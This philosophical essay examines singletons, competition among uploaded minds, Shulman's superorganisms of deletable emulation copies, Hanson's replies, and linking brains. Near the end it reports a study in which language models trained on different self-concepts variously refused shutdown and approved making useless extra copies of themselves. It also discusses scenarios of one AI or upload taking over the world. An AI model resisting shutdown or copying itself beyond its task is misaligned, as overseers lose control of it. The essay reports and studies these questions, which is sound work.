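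In the conflict between North and South, an agreement that both sides keep saves all 40 that fighting would destroy, and fusion could save no more. If inspectors and a court use up 5, fusion could improve on the agreement by at most 5, and only if merging two minds used up nothing. Efficiency would justify fusion only if that gain outweighed whatever the people of North and South lost by no longer being separate.

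## Nick Bostrom's singleton, one decision-maker that may contain many persons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the name "singleton" to a world in which one agency has the final say. Most singletons would leave people as separate as they are now, although Tyler equated a singleton with one big organism.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach, but the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect each other.

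A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody can threaten or thwart. Bostrom also mentions a "transcending upload", a human mind that moves to a computer, becomes superintelligent through enhancement and then takes over the world.

Two of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to accept the same basic values. He counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense. The other is a self-enforcing moral code, such as one that requires followers to favor each other. Once enough people obey it, everyone else does better by joining, so the code may spread to the whole world. It would be a singleton if it were detailed enough to coordinate what the world does.

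Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". Like a liberal democracy, it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. Even a superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. Yudkowsky's guardian, which would protect humans while they matured, could be a singleton of this kind.

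### Why one big organism is only one kind of singleton

Bostrom's singleton does not require anyone to fuse, and natural selection can continue inside it. Tyler gets both points wrong at the end of *One Big Organism*, where he states that Bostrom has written about a large-scale fusion of organisms that eliminates natural selection and calls the result a singleton. Neither a singleton nor Tyler's merged organism has outside rivals.

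A fused organism would be one kind of singleton if it could keep itself from breaking up. The other kinds need enough rational unity to settle disputes at the highest level, but not shared experience. Bostrom did not ask the four questions about mergers, so the answers in this table are inferences from what each form requires.

| Form | Separate experience? | Memory and character kept? | Can members refuse? | Can anyone undo it? |
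|---|---|---|---|---|
| World republic | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the law | Perhaps, by vote |
| World dictatorship | Yes, for those it spares | Yes, unless it edits minds | No | Probably not |
| Superintelligent machine that only guards | Yes | Yes | On most matters | Only if the machine allows it |
| Shared values | Yes | Memory yes, character partly | Yes, but few would want to | Only if values change |
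| Self-enforcing moral code | Yes | Yes | At a price | If enough people stop enforcing it |
| Fused organism | Perhaps not | Doubtful | Not after joining | Probably not |

A dictatorship could do badly on three of the four questions without fusing any minds. Bostrom lists mind control among the technologies that might help a singleton form. A ruler who used it could leave each subject with a separate stream of experience but no power to object, like the worker in Goetz's world whose employer can rewrite the worker's thoughts.

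Shared values could also erode individuality without a merger. Everyone would keep their own memories, but Parfit gave extra weight to distinctive psychological links, and a person's values are often among the most distinctive. The loss would depend largely on how much people agreed on. Few people would lose their character by agreeing not to murder, but most might lose much of it if everyone agreed on how to spend every evening.

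The last column is the least favourable. A republic that *can* prevent threats to itself could still let its citizens vote to dissolve it. But a province that left and built its own army would end the singleton, so any singleton that wants to last has the same reason as Tyler's organism to forbid secession.

### How competition could eliminate persons

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that competition could threaten minds and that unity might be the only protection. He raises this possibility to weaken the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has done so until now, but he does not claim that the bad outcome will happen.

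His first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, resembles the world of rented minds that Goetz described four years later. People upload their minds and make many copies. Engineers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the module for arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that meet a common standard can be combined with more of the other modules. This makes them more productive and creates pressure to standardize the rest.

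An upload that buys arithmetic services when it needs them is more efficient than one that maintains its own arithmetic module. Uploads next outsource language, and eventually even decisions about their personal lives, which a hired "executive-module" makes after scanning their goals. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, lose out to the others over time.

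The result might be huge colonies of modules, smarter than anything alive today, with nobody conscious among them. We usually assume that a company has no feelings beyond those of the people in it, and that removing a diseased part of a brain does not harm that part. If only things like companies and brain parts remained, there might be no one whose welfare mattered, and Bostrom describes this as, in a sense, "an uninhabited society".

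At best, this process absorbs the original people, whose skills continue in the colonies after they themselves are gone. Prices could drive it without anyone planning a merger or any single purchase looking like a death, so it could resemble the loss of 5% a year.

Bostrom admits that modules might work best in sets of roughly human size, for example if a language module has to be tailored to a particular mathematics module. His scenario also assumes that the colonies lack consciousness. But our brains consist of parts that exchange a great deal of information, so a colony whose parts did the same might be conscious too. The world would then contain conscious beings, though perhaps none that anyone today would recognise as a person.

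In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious, but the fittest way to live is non-stop drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Love, humour, games and friendship become rare or disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom argues that leisure might become unaffordable. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and today it does, partly because people want few children and take years to raise them. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double within days. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall to near subsistence, and a mind that spent time on a hobby might not be able to pay for its computing.

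Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail, because many such displays exist to attract mates and uploads don't need mates. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, which might use far fewer resources than proving them by writing poetry.

### Hobbyists and full-time workers

Bostrom calls agents that stay conscious and keep such interests *eudaemonic agents*, from the Greek for flourishing. They pursue well-being even though this somewhat reduces their fitness. Competitors could therefore cause them to lose their resources and die out, or to survive with an ever smaller share of the total.

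Suppose that hobbyists own 99% of all wealth and increase it by 2% a year, while full-time workers own 1% and increase it by 5%. The workers own half of everything after

$$n=\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.05/1.02)}\approx\frac{4.595}{0.02899}\approx159\text{ years.}$$

By then the hobbyists are about 23 times as rich as at the start. After 300 years they are about 380 times as rich but own less than 2% of the total. Nobody has died or given up a hobby, so the hobbyists have lost only in the second sense. Bostrom still considers this a disaster, because the workers use up resources that could have supported flourishing lives. But it is much less bad for the hobbyists, unless the workers later take what the hobbyists own. Bostrom doubts that the hobbyists could prevent that in the long run.

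One response is to stop agents like the full-time workers from arising. Error checks could make copying almost perfect, but minds also change by learning, and new combinations of modules may behave unpredictably. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them, and thinks a society static enough to prevent all such changes would be undesirable.

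The other response is to change which minds succeed, which a government could do by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their own abilities. In the example, a yearly levy of about 2.9% on the workers' wealth would cut their growth to 2% and keep the shares constant, even if the government did nothing with the money.

Without a government, the hobbyists could try to protect themselves by paying for their hobbies out of their own wealth, but Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Powerful competitors might rob them or influence the law. The hobbyists' values, or those of their descendants, might drift. And the survival of flourishing minds is a public good, so even if a million people want it, each knows that their own contribution will hardly matter.

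A single country could impose the levy, but its economy would then grow more slowly than those of countries without one. In the Price equation's terms, the levy removes the workers' advantage *within* the country, but selection *between* countries still favours those that don't charge it. Countries might even drop the levy early because they expect to fall behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitors to overtake it if it is less productive. The loss of rivals here removes a penalty for enjoying life, whereas in Tyler's organism it would remove a check on cheats.

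The word "only" is partly a matter of definition, because if several independent countries reliably enforced the levy everywhere, their alliance would count as a singleton. The argument also depends on how easy it is to defend a border. A country of hobbyists that nobody could conquer might last indefinitely while its share of the world shrank.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if the dispute led to war. He expects shifting alliances, with hobbyists and their competitors on both sides. If minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, the hobbyists on the winning side might be safe forever. The winning alliance would then be a singleton, though war would be a wasteful and dangerous way to form one.

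In a footnote, Bostrom suggests a smaller protection that is directly relevant to gradual mergers. Before modifying their own minds, people could make a "safety pact" that lets someone they trust reverse any change they would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to do this. But under strong competition, people who made such pacts might lose to people who didn't, so the pacts would probably need a singleton's protection too.

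A singleton does not require minds to fuse, and Bostrom concludes that it "need not resemble a monolithic culture or a hive mind". It would have to restrain only the agents that threatened to take the hobbyists' place in the economy. Other agents could be useful, and robots without feelings might increase the hobbyists' resources.

### The costs of having only one

The main risk Bostrom admits is that a singleton might be bad. States can also go bad, but if a singleton does, the whole civilisation goes bad too.

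In a world of many states, other states limit the damage a bad one does. Competitors can overtake it if its economy is ruinous, or other states may intervene. Its people can emigrate, inventions from abroad can eventually reach those who stay, and better societies elsewhere can inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Even if it left every mind separate, someone who wanted to refuse its demands would have nowhere to go.

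A good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping different societies within its borders, so that each could learn from the others. This would help a singleton that wanted to correct mistakes, but a tyrant might well abolish the arrangement.

A singleton might also last forever. Surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could stop any internal challenge from arising, so an oppressive regime might become permanent as well as global. A fused organism with corrupted values would also contain no separate person to notice the corruption, whereas some citizens of a bad republic may still know that it is bad.

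In 2005 Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. He also expected technologies such as reliable lie detection and AI to help, though he noted that cryptography might make centralised control harder.

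The historical trend is real but uneven. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom's opinion is also poor support for a prediction of fusion. If there were a 60% chance of a singleton, and a 10% chance that a singleton would be a fused organism, the chance of fusion would be 6%.

### Goetz's objection to the word

In the comments on *Beyond the Reach of God*, Goetz called the concept of a "singleton" misleading. He warned that talk of a top-level mind hides other places where consciousness might exist, and he thought "just at the top" was probably the wrong answer to where in a large system it exists.

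A world ruled by one machine would be a singleton whether ten billion people lived there much as they pleased or the machine ruled over Bostrom's mindless colonies. The term therefore omits the difference that matters most to anyone who might live there.

In Bostrom's defence, his definition covers only who makes decisions, not who has experiences. A singleton could be a self-enforcing moral code, which has no central mind, so any consciousness in it would belong to its members. Bostrom also spends much of *The Future of Human Evolution* on which beings in an advanced society would be conscious. The objection therefore applies better to Tyler's use of the word than to Bostrom's. But Tyler cited both of Bostrom's papers and still took a singleton to be a single organism, which suggests that the word misleads people.

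Goetz's question also matters for Bostrom's remedy, because a singleton that taxed some kinds of mind and subsidised others would have to know which ones were conscious. If it assumed that modules feel nothing, as Bostrom says we assume of a piece of brain tissue, it might treat trillions of conscious beings as tools.

Goetz preferred an ecosystem or a balance of power. He suspected that Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that would act on humanity's considered wishes required a singleton, and he described the alternative to competition as "a totalitarian machine". Bostrom's broad definition weakens this contrast, because a singleton can permit much competition inside it.

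Goetz and Bostrom both feared that love and enjoyment might disappear, but Goetz expected this to happen if competition ended and Bostrom if it continued unchecked. Both could be right, because competition favoured love among our ancestors, whose children needed years of care, but might not among minds that can copy themselves in a day. If competition stopped, selection would neither favour love nor work against it, and its survival would depend on what people or their rulers chose to preserve.

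### One power or many in recent work

Writers on AI have since compared a world with one dominant power to a world with many. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* says that if very capable AI arrives soon, most plausible scenarios lean towards one dominant power, but it asks readers to consider a world with many. Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) compares what each outcome would mean for humans. He uses "monotheism" for a world that one AI controls and "polytheism" for a world of many AIs with roughly equal power.

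If there were only one AI, people's future would depend on its values. They might keep their property and their way of life, but only as long as the AI allowed it. If its makers got its values wrong, they would have no second chance, whereas with many AIs they could learn from the first failures and build better ones. The other AIs might also restrain a dangerous one, as societies restrain criminals, provided that attack is not much easier than defence.

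But Millidge also sees Bostrom's danger in the world of many AIs. An AI that devotes some of its effort to helping humans may lose to one that devotes everything to expansion. Even without this competition, AIs that learn from each other could drift away from caring about humans, since almost any random change in their values would be for the worse.

A balance of power might not keep minds distinct either. Millidge thinks AIs might exchange parts of their minds, as bacteria exchange genes, and that this could make them more alike. If uploaded people did the same, they could blend into each other even in a world that never had a single ruler.

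*The value of moral diversity*, from the research group Forethought, estimates that the best number of people to share control of the future is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. The author's overall best guess is higher, because the models leave out considerations such as fairness.

One of its models concerns rare people who would devote vast resources to what is truly good. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, while most people care little about distant galaxies and would let others have them. The model's results below assume, as in one of Forethought's examples, that one person in 10,000 is such an idealist and one in 10,000 is a rival. They also assume that one in a million would destroy everything and could do so alone, which Forethought considers unlikely.

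| Powerholders | Idealists' expected share if nobody destroys everything | Chance that nobody does | Expected value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01% | almost 100% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 99% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 37% | 18% |

On these assumptions, the best number of powerholders is about 27,000. The exact figure means little, since the rates are guesses, but a single powerholder does very badly because that person is unlikely to be an idealist.

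The model counts only powerholders, so billions of people could live under any of these arrangements. It does distinguish two kinds of singleton, however. If 27,000 people govern together, they count as 27,000 powerholders, but if they fuse, they count as one. The fused mind might inherit a trace of each idealist's aims. If desires combined as Parfit suggested, though, the wishes of two or three idealists would have little influence against those of nearly 27,000 others.

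Forethought also expects powerholders to think better about their values when equals disagree with them, whereas a lone ruler may hear only from dependants who are afraid to argue. Most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred. A fused mind could create critics inside itself, but they would depend on it as completely as a dictator's advisers depend on the dictator.

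Many powerholders could also solve the public-good problem that Bostrom described. Suppose a million people each value a unit of spending on the survival of flourishing minds at only a hundred-thousandth of a unit spent on their private projects. Nobody would pay for it alone. But if each gives one unit on condition that all the others do, the million units spent are worth 10 units of private spending to each person. In general, such a deal benefits everyone when the number of people is greater than one divided by the value each puts on a unit of shared spending, relative to a unit of private spending. Someone has to make sure that everybody pays, and a singleton could do that.

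Common control could also prevent useful deals. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a tyranny of the majority might ban the most valuable things. It lists intense concentration of power and "evolutionary futures" as separate dangers, both of which worry Bostrom. Forethought's related 2025 essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, considers partial agreement about ethics, combined with trade or compromise, the most likely route to a mostly great future. A completely fused mind would have nobody to trade with, but a world republic could allow such trade if its constitution protected minorities.

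## Teams of copied minds that accept deletion

Copies of one person who all wanted the same things could act almost as one without joining their minds. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group would have a great deal of rational unity but no phenomenal unity, since each copy would have its own stream of experience. Shulman, then a visiting fellow at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, argued that competition would tend to make these groups dominant.

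### From copying to loyalty

Shulman started from the fact that people work better at some times than at others. An emulation could save its state regularly and identify the state in which it worked best. For a short task, a manager could start a copy from that state, let it do the task, delete it and run another fresh copy on the same computer. For a longer job, a copy would first learn what the job required and then save a new state for starting other copies.

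He thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose an emulation does 100 units of work in its best hour, averages 50 an hour over an eight-hour workday, and spends the other 16 hours resting and sleeping. It produces 400 units a day. A computer that repeatedly runs a copy for its best hour and then deletes it would produce 2,400 units and delete 24 copies a day.

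Deletion would also speed up training. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, start the next round from those that did best and delete the rest. It could use the same method to test changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expected most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so volunteers would risk this as well as deletion.

Copies could trust each other because they would begin with the same motives. Examiners could test one copy exhaustively, including in staged situations, and inspect its software directly. What they learned would apply to every copy from the same saved state. Different experiences might then make the copies' values diverge, so members could agree to be deleted after a limited time. Shulman's organism would delete every part before it had time to change, whereas Tyler's conquering organism would check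 its new parts for mutants.

People might accept deletion if they share Parfit's view that psychological links matter and identity does not. Shulman suggested that, for them, being replaced by a copy made the night before might be no worse than forgetting a night of carousing, a comparison he credited to the economist Robin Hanson. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman noted that this question was about a copy who comes after the original. Members of a superorganism are more like siblings, copies with a common ancestor, and the survey did not cover that case.

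Other people might accept deletion as a sacrifice. A soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Whoever chose the people to scan could look for such attitudes as well as skill.

Even an emulation that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to make them loyal to each other. If A makes copies B and C and cares equally about both, A will usually do best if each copy cares about the other as much as itself. Otherwise B might sacrifice C to save itself.

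### From loyalty to selection between groups

As Bostrom also argued, cheap copying would push incomes down to subsistence, which for an emulation is roughly the rent of its hardware. Suppose a computer rents for $1 a day, and an ordinary emulation, which refuses to die for a group, earns just enough to pay for it. A superorganism whose members do 20% more work on the same computer can keep adding members until the price of work has fallen by a sixth. The ordinary emulation then earns $0.83 a day and soon can't afford to keep running.

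Selection here acts between lineages and very little within them, because frequent resets remove most of the variation. In this respect, Shulman's groups resemble an animal's body much more than Tyler's merged firms and states do. They would also be better at protecting their inventions. A company that trains an excellent emulation earns little if pirates copy it without limit, but members of a superorganism could limit their own copying even without a law requiring it.

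A country could ban superorganisms, but it might fall behind. If two economies start out equal, and the one with superorganisms doubles every three weeks while the other doubles every four, the first will be about 20 times as large after a year.

Shulman's most extreme example is a war between two powers. Each can destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. For ordinary individuals, who would each face a 90% chance of death, attacking would be a disaster. For a superorganism, Shulman wrote, it would be no worse than everyday deletion and replacement. If the survivors doubled their numbers every three weeks, they would make up the loss in ten weeks. But the comparison to everyday deletion holds only if the dead have close duplicates among the living. If the copies had led separate lives for years, most of these deaths would be like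 the deaths of ordinary individuals.

The same methods might also help keep the peace. Two governments that distrusted each other could send out joint inspection teams, made up of copies from both sides, and allow them to send only short public messages. Regular resets would make the inspectors forget whatever else they had seen. In the earlier conflict between North and South, such a team could confirm that North had a secret weapon without telling South how to defend against it. Shulman thought many such arrangements could together form a singleton, which might prevent ruinous competition. He also warned that a government with one loyal copy to watch each resident could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

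### Hanson's reply

Hanson disagreed with much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He accepted that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that it requires such closely shared values. Members of a group can want exactly the same thing and still coordinate badly. The AI teams that shared budgets and clinics lend his view some support, though each agent worked for a different user.

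Hanson also thought that values become harder to share as groups grow. They are more uniform within a brain than across a species, and within a firm than across a nation. He suspected that Shulman pictured values as a small file that every part of a large mind could easily store. If values are instead mixed up with everything else a mind has learned, then parts that adapt to different circumstances will come to want different things, and finding and removing the differences could be difficult. Even if more sharing were worthwhile, that would only mean that like-minded groups should be somewhat larger than they are now, not that one of them should cover the world.

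Resetting everyone to one saved state also discards what they learn on the job. Copies with different tasks would adapt to them, and those adaptations might be hard to combine in a single mind. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. If a generalist works only 70% as well as a specialist, the sixfold gain from running copies only in their best hours shrinks to about fourfold, and a twofold gain shrinks to 1.4-fold. Shulman could answer that the group might save a separate state for each trade. But each state would have its own history and need its own loyalty tests, and the group would start to look like an ordinary firm, except that it would still delete its workers.

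Making minds more loyal might have drawbacks too. Hanson argued that genes and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing them closer to a Borg-like ideal would sacrifice something else, such as mental agility. This is plausible, but our ancestors' teammates were rarely their clones, so evolution put little pressure on people to become as loyal as Shulman's copies need to be. It may be possible to make minds more loyal than Hanson allowed without sacrificing much.

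He thought that property, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains at lower cost. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough, and they did not need to share values with their competitors. Emulations could even agree, before a copy was made, that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computing. This would select for people who accept such deals peacefully, but finding them would take much less selection than finding people devoted to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights among copies of the same person would cost little more.

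Someone would still have to enforce the contract against a copy who changed their mind, whereas a loyal group would not need enforcement. So the saving is smaller than Hanson suggests, although his reply is still strong against the idea of a single worldwide group. He conceded that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would coordinate a bit more easily.

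A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post made a simpler objection: a superorganism needs particular values, not just shared ones. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, none will volunteer to be deleted, and they will disagree about which of them to delete.

### Clans and one-day copies

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) later described a society of emulations. All the copies of one original human make up a clan, and most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each with a single name such as "John". Members trust their clan more than we trust our families, and each clan handles finance, legal liability and wage negotiations as a unit. But clan members also work in firms, in teams that combine different ways of thinking, so clans are much looser than superorganisms.

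"Spurs" do most of the work. An emulation makes these copies at the start of a workday, and they end or retire when it is over. Many of their tasks take about an hour of the copy's own time. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from the work, the trade-off he had raised against Shulman. Spurs could also keep secrets. For example, a police spur might study someone's private records and report only violations of the law.

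Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur not as death but as "a part of them they choose not to remember". Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, glosses "end" as "die". Hanson's wording takes the perspective of the emulations that survive, since the spur itself will no longer exist and so is not choosing to forget anything.

The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that these emulations would be free to choose. On Econlib (2016), he asked why their creators would not drive them with hunger, pain or the threat of sudden death. He also argued there that robot-like emulations would belong to their human owners' teams and have no reason to form clans. Hanson allows that slavery is possible but thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from it. That weakens the motive for owning an emulation, but in such a competitive world an employer might still use threats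 to get slightly more work out of one.

### Three deletions

Suppose Ann, an emulation with forty years of memories, makes a copy of herself called Bea. Bea remembers everything Ann remembers, including deciding to make the copy.

In the first case, Bea works until five and then someone deletes her, while Ann carries on. Forty years contain over 230,000 waking hours, and Ann lacks only the eight that Bea spent at work. Memory and character carry over almost completely, so the loss looks like a gap in memory. The gap could still matter if, for example, Bea spent the afternoon making peace with her brother. Ann would still be angry with him that evening, and he wouldn't know why unless someone told him.

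The answer about experience is less comforting. The person who wakes up after a night of drinking is the one who went out, but Bea does not turn into Ann at five o'clock, since Ann has been having her own afternoon. The comparison works well for Ann before the copying, when she can look forward to a life that leaves out one afternoon, but much less well for Bea at one minute to five. A follower of Parfit can say that Ann has nearly everything that matters and that Bea's remaining fear is a mistake. But Bea's stream of experience will stop with no continuation of its own, and she can mind that without believing in souls.

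Whether anyone can undo the deletion depends on what they saved. Hanson thinks it would be practical for emulations to store their state every five minutes of their own time. If someone stores Bea at five, her end is more like a dreamless sleep from which she may or may not wake.

In the second case, Bea lives apart from Ann for twenty years before someone deletes her. Using the earlier assumption that people lose 5% of their remaining links each year, each woman still has about 358 of every 1,000 links to the person they both were. They do not forget the same things, though. If they forget independently, only about

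$$1000\times(0.95^{20})^2\approx129$$

of the links remain in both, and the number drops below half in the seventh year. (In practice, both would probably keep the deepest ones, so the overlap after twenty years should be somewhere between 129 and 358.) Ann also has none of what Bea has learned, made or come to love since the split. She is now more like an identical twin who shared Bea's youth. Bea's end looks like a death, and restarting the copy from twenty years ago would not reverse it.

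In the third case, Ann is gone, nobody has a saved state, and Bea is the last copy. Deleting her is annihilation, even if she is only eight hours old. This case differs from the first only in whether Ann still exists, perhaps in another city, and Bea may have no way of knowing. If ten copies each agree to deletion on the understanding that the others will carry on, and a scheduling error deletes all ten in one evening, none of them consented to that outcome.

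The timing of consent matters for similar reasons. Before nine o'clock there is only one woman to ask, and she is about to have two continuers, like the man in Parfit's case of division. She can expect to go on as Ann whatever happens to Bea, so she gives up little by agreeing. By five o'clock, the whole loss falls on Bea. She remembers agreeing, and she would never have existed without the agreement, which is the attraction of Hanson's contracts, but the woman who agreed was not facing what Bea faces now.

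On the first day, the person who signed the agreement is almost exactly like Bea. After twenty years, Bea has about a third of her original links to that person. Over that time the agreement loses authority and deletion gradually becomes a death, so a fair contract would have to expire unless the copy renewed it.

Asking copies for consent only just before deletion isn't enough. A superorganism would choose people who are likely to agree, and Shulman expected it to strengthen their willingness through the same experiments that improved their work. If its managers have already deleted the versions that refused, a remaining copy's consent is weak evidence that deletion is good for that copy.

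We would have more reason to believe that copies accept deletion if they chose it over a decent alternative, such as retirement at a slow speed. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so Bea could retire at a thousandth of normal speed for about a thousandth of the cost. These costs would add up, since someone who retired one copy a day would, after 1,000 days, be paying as much as it costs to run one more emulation at full speed.

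### Many instances of one AI model

Companies already run many instances of a single AI model at once. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) applied its argument to intelligent programs in general. In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" would keep sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learned. Reabsorbing that learning would answer Hanson's objection about wasted learning and, for a copied person, close the memory gap that deletion leaves. Patel gave his picture a 25% chance of being roughly right. He did not think one giant firm had to result, because a firm's plans would still need the test of profit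 and loss.

It is less clear what ends when an AI instance does. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes passages in which he calls the underlying series of instances a thread. Each instance receives the conversation so far, which works roughly like memory. On this view, a million conversations have a million interlocutors, who all start from the same state, as Ann and Bea did.

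The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the steps of a conversation have too little in common for anyone to persist through them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reply in *Where is the Mind?* that a model carries forward much more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, each prediction made 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) into a text draws on 64,000 channels from earlier positions. Keeling and Street (2026) also argue that a character can be psychologically continuous across several instances.

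AI instances resemble copied persons in how they can be copied, reset and tested, since they start from one saved state and a test of one is evidence about the rest. The resemblance is weak when it comes to what they could lose by being deleted. Bea woke up with forty years of memories and a brother, whereas a new instance has no earlier life of its own, and nobody has established that it experiences anything. A company can also store a conversation and resume it later, so ending one is often easy to reverse.

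People also have some idea of who they are before they are copied, but developers can give a model almost any idea of what it is. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on different answers to what "I" refers to, using 1,200 short dialogues for each answer. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then proposed shutting down the current deployment and handing its work to an identical one. The original models approved in 47% of their responses. Versions trained to identify with something that can exist in many places, such as their weights or their goal, approved in 74–95%, and versions trained to identify with one running process approved in 11%.

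The models made these choices in imaginary scenarios, not when facing a real shutdown. But the results suggest that a developer could get a model to accept or refuse deletion without ever calling deletion good or bad. The versions that mostly accepted replacement also approved making an extra copy of themselves in 42–53% of responses, compared with 15% for the original models, even though the copy would do nothing useful. Shulman had relied on loyal copies to refrain from excess copying.

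## Joining living brains

The copies in Shulman's superorganisms cooperate closely, but each has its own stream of experience. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes how living people might go further and connect their brains. In the resulting "coalesced mind", anything one person could consciously recall would eventually be available to the other. An economist joined to a physicist might notice that a puzzle in economics had already come up in physics, although separately neither would have known to ask the other.

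### An artificial extension of the cortex

Sotala and Valpola's preferred method uses an exocortex, a device that works like an extra piece of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. An implant would connect the device to its owner's brain, which would gradually learn to use it. The owner could then link their exocortex to another person's.

If most of the cortex runs variations of one algorithm, engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different ones. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally processes sound, that area developed visual representations. Human adults can learn to see, in a way, through a display that stimulates the tongue.

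But adult brains are less flexible than young ones. An adult who loses the area that handles colour may never see colour again, because the rest of the cortex has already specialised. Sotala and Valpola attribute this to a lifetime of learning, not to different algorithms, and suggest adding fresh areas to the exocortex as needed. That would help the exocortex adapt to the brain, but it wouldn't make the brain more flexible, and anyone old enough to consent to an exocortex would already have a specialised brain.

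Their second assumption is about attention. According to the biased-competition model, rival interpretations of the input compete within each cortical area, and signals from other areas strengthen the interpretations that fit what those areas represent. If a shape could be either a rope or a snake, signals from an area that has detected a hiss strengthen the snake interpretation. Through many such interactions, the areas come to represent the same thing at the same time. An exocortex that followed the same rules could join this process if it had enough connections with the brain for each to influence which interpretation wins in the other.

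Sotala and Valpola claim to explain only the mechanisms of attention and leave open why there is any experience at all. So even if they are right, two people could come to attend to the same things, and it would still be unclear whether they had one stream of experience or two.

Finally, they assume that the cortex can move information from place to place. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, forms new long-term memories, which the cortex gradually takes over without the person noticing. As its owner's brain aged, an exocortex might take over memories in the same way. This would be a slow kind of uploading, though the device would also have to replace the parts of the brain outside the cortex.

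Once the device was in place, each side would have to learn from experience what the other's signals meant before any of this worked. Sotala and Valpola expect this learning to take at least days and more likely months or years.

### From messages to a single mind

Sotala and Valpola describe several degrees of joining. They did not ask the four questions about mergers, so the last four columns of the table are inferences.

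| What the pair shares | Separate experience? | Memory and character kept? | Can each refuse? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages: tastes, images, ideas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by disconnecting |
| Copied memories | Yes | Yes, but diluted | Yes | The link, but not its effects |
| One store of memories, several trains of thought | Probably | Memory yes, character partly | Perhaps | Doubtful |
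| One store and one train of thought | Perhaps not | Both sets, blended | No | Perhaps |

People might send messages through exocortices with a standard interface. They would have to learn the interface once, like a language, and could then link with strangers and exchange whole scenes faster than they could describe them in words.

The last row shows what Sotala and Valpola expect from wiring two brains together without an exocortex. They compare this to reversing a split-brain operation, in which surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres between the brain's hemispheres. They think the operation results in two conscious minds, one in each hemisphere, so adding similar connections between two people should produce one mind with the knowledge of both. Cutting those connections might bring back two minds much like the originals, neither of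 which could reach the other's knowledge.

Sotala and Valpola prefer an exocortex because it might let each person keep a separate train of thought. Two trains of thought in one biological brain would interfere with each other, but a device could keep the patterns of activity apart while both drew on the same memories. This arrangement looks better for the people in it but harder to leave, since both people would have changed the shared memories and many of those memories would belong to neither. They list as an open question whether there is a stage after which splitting would cause serious damage.

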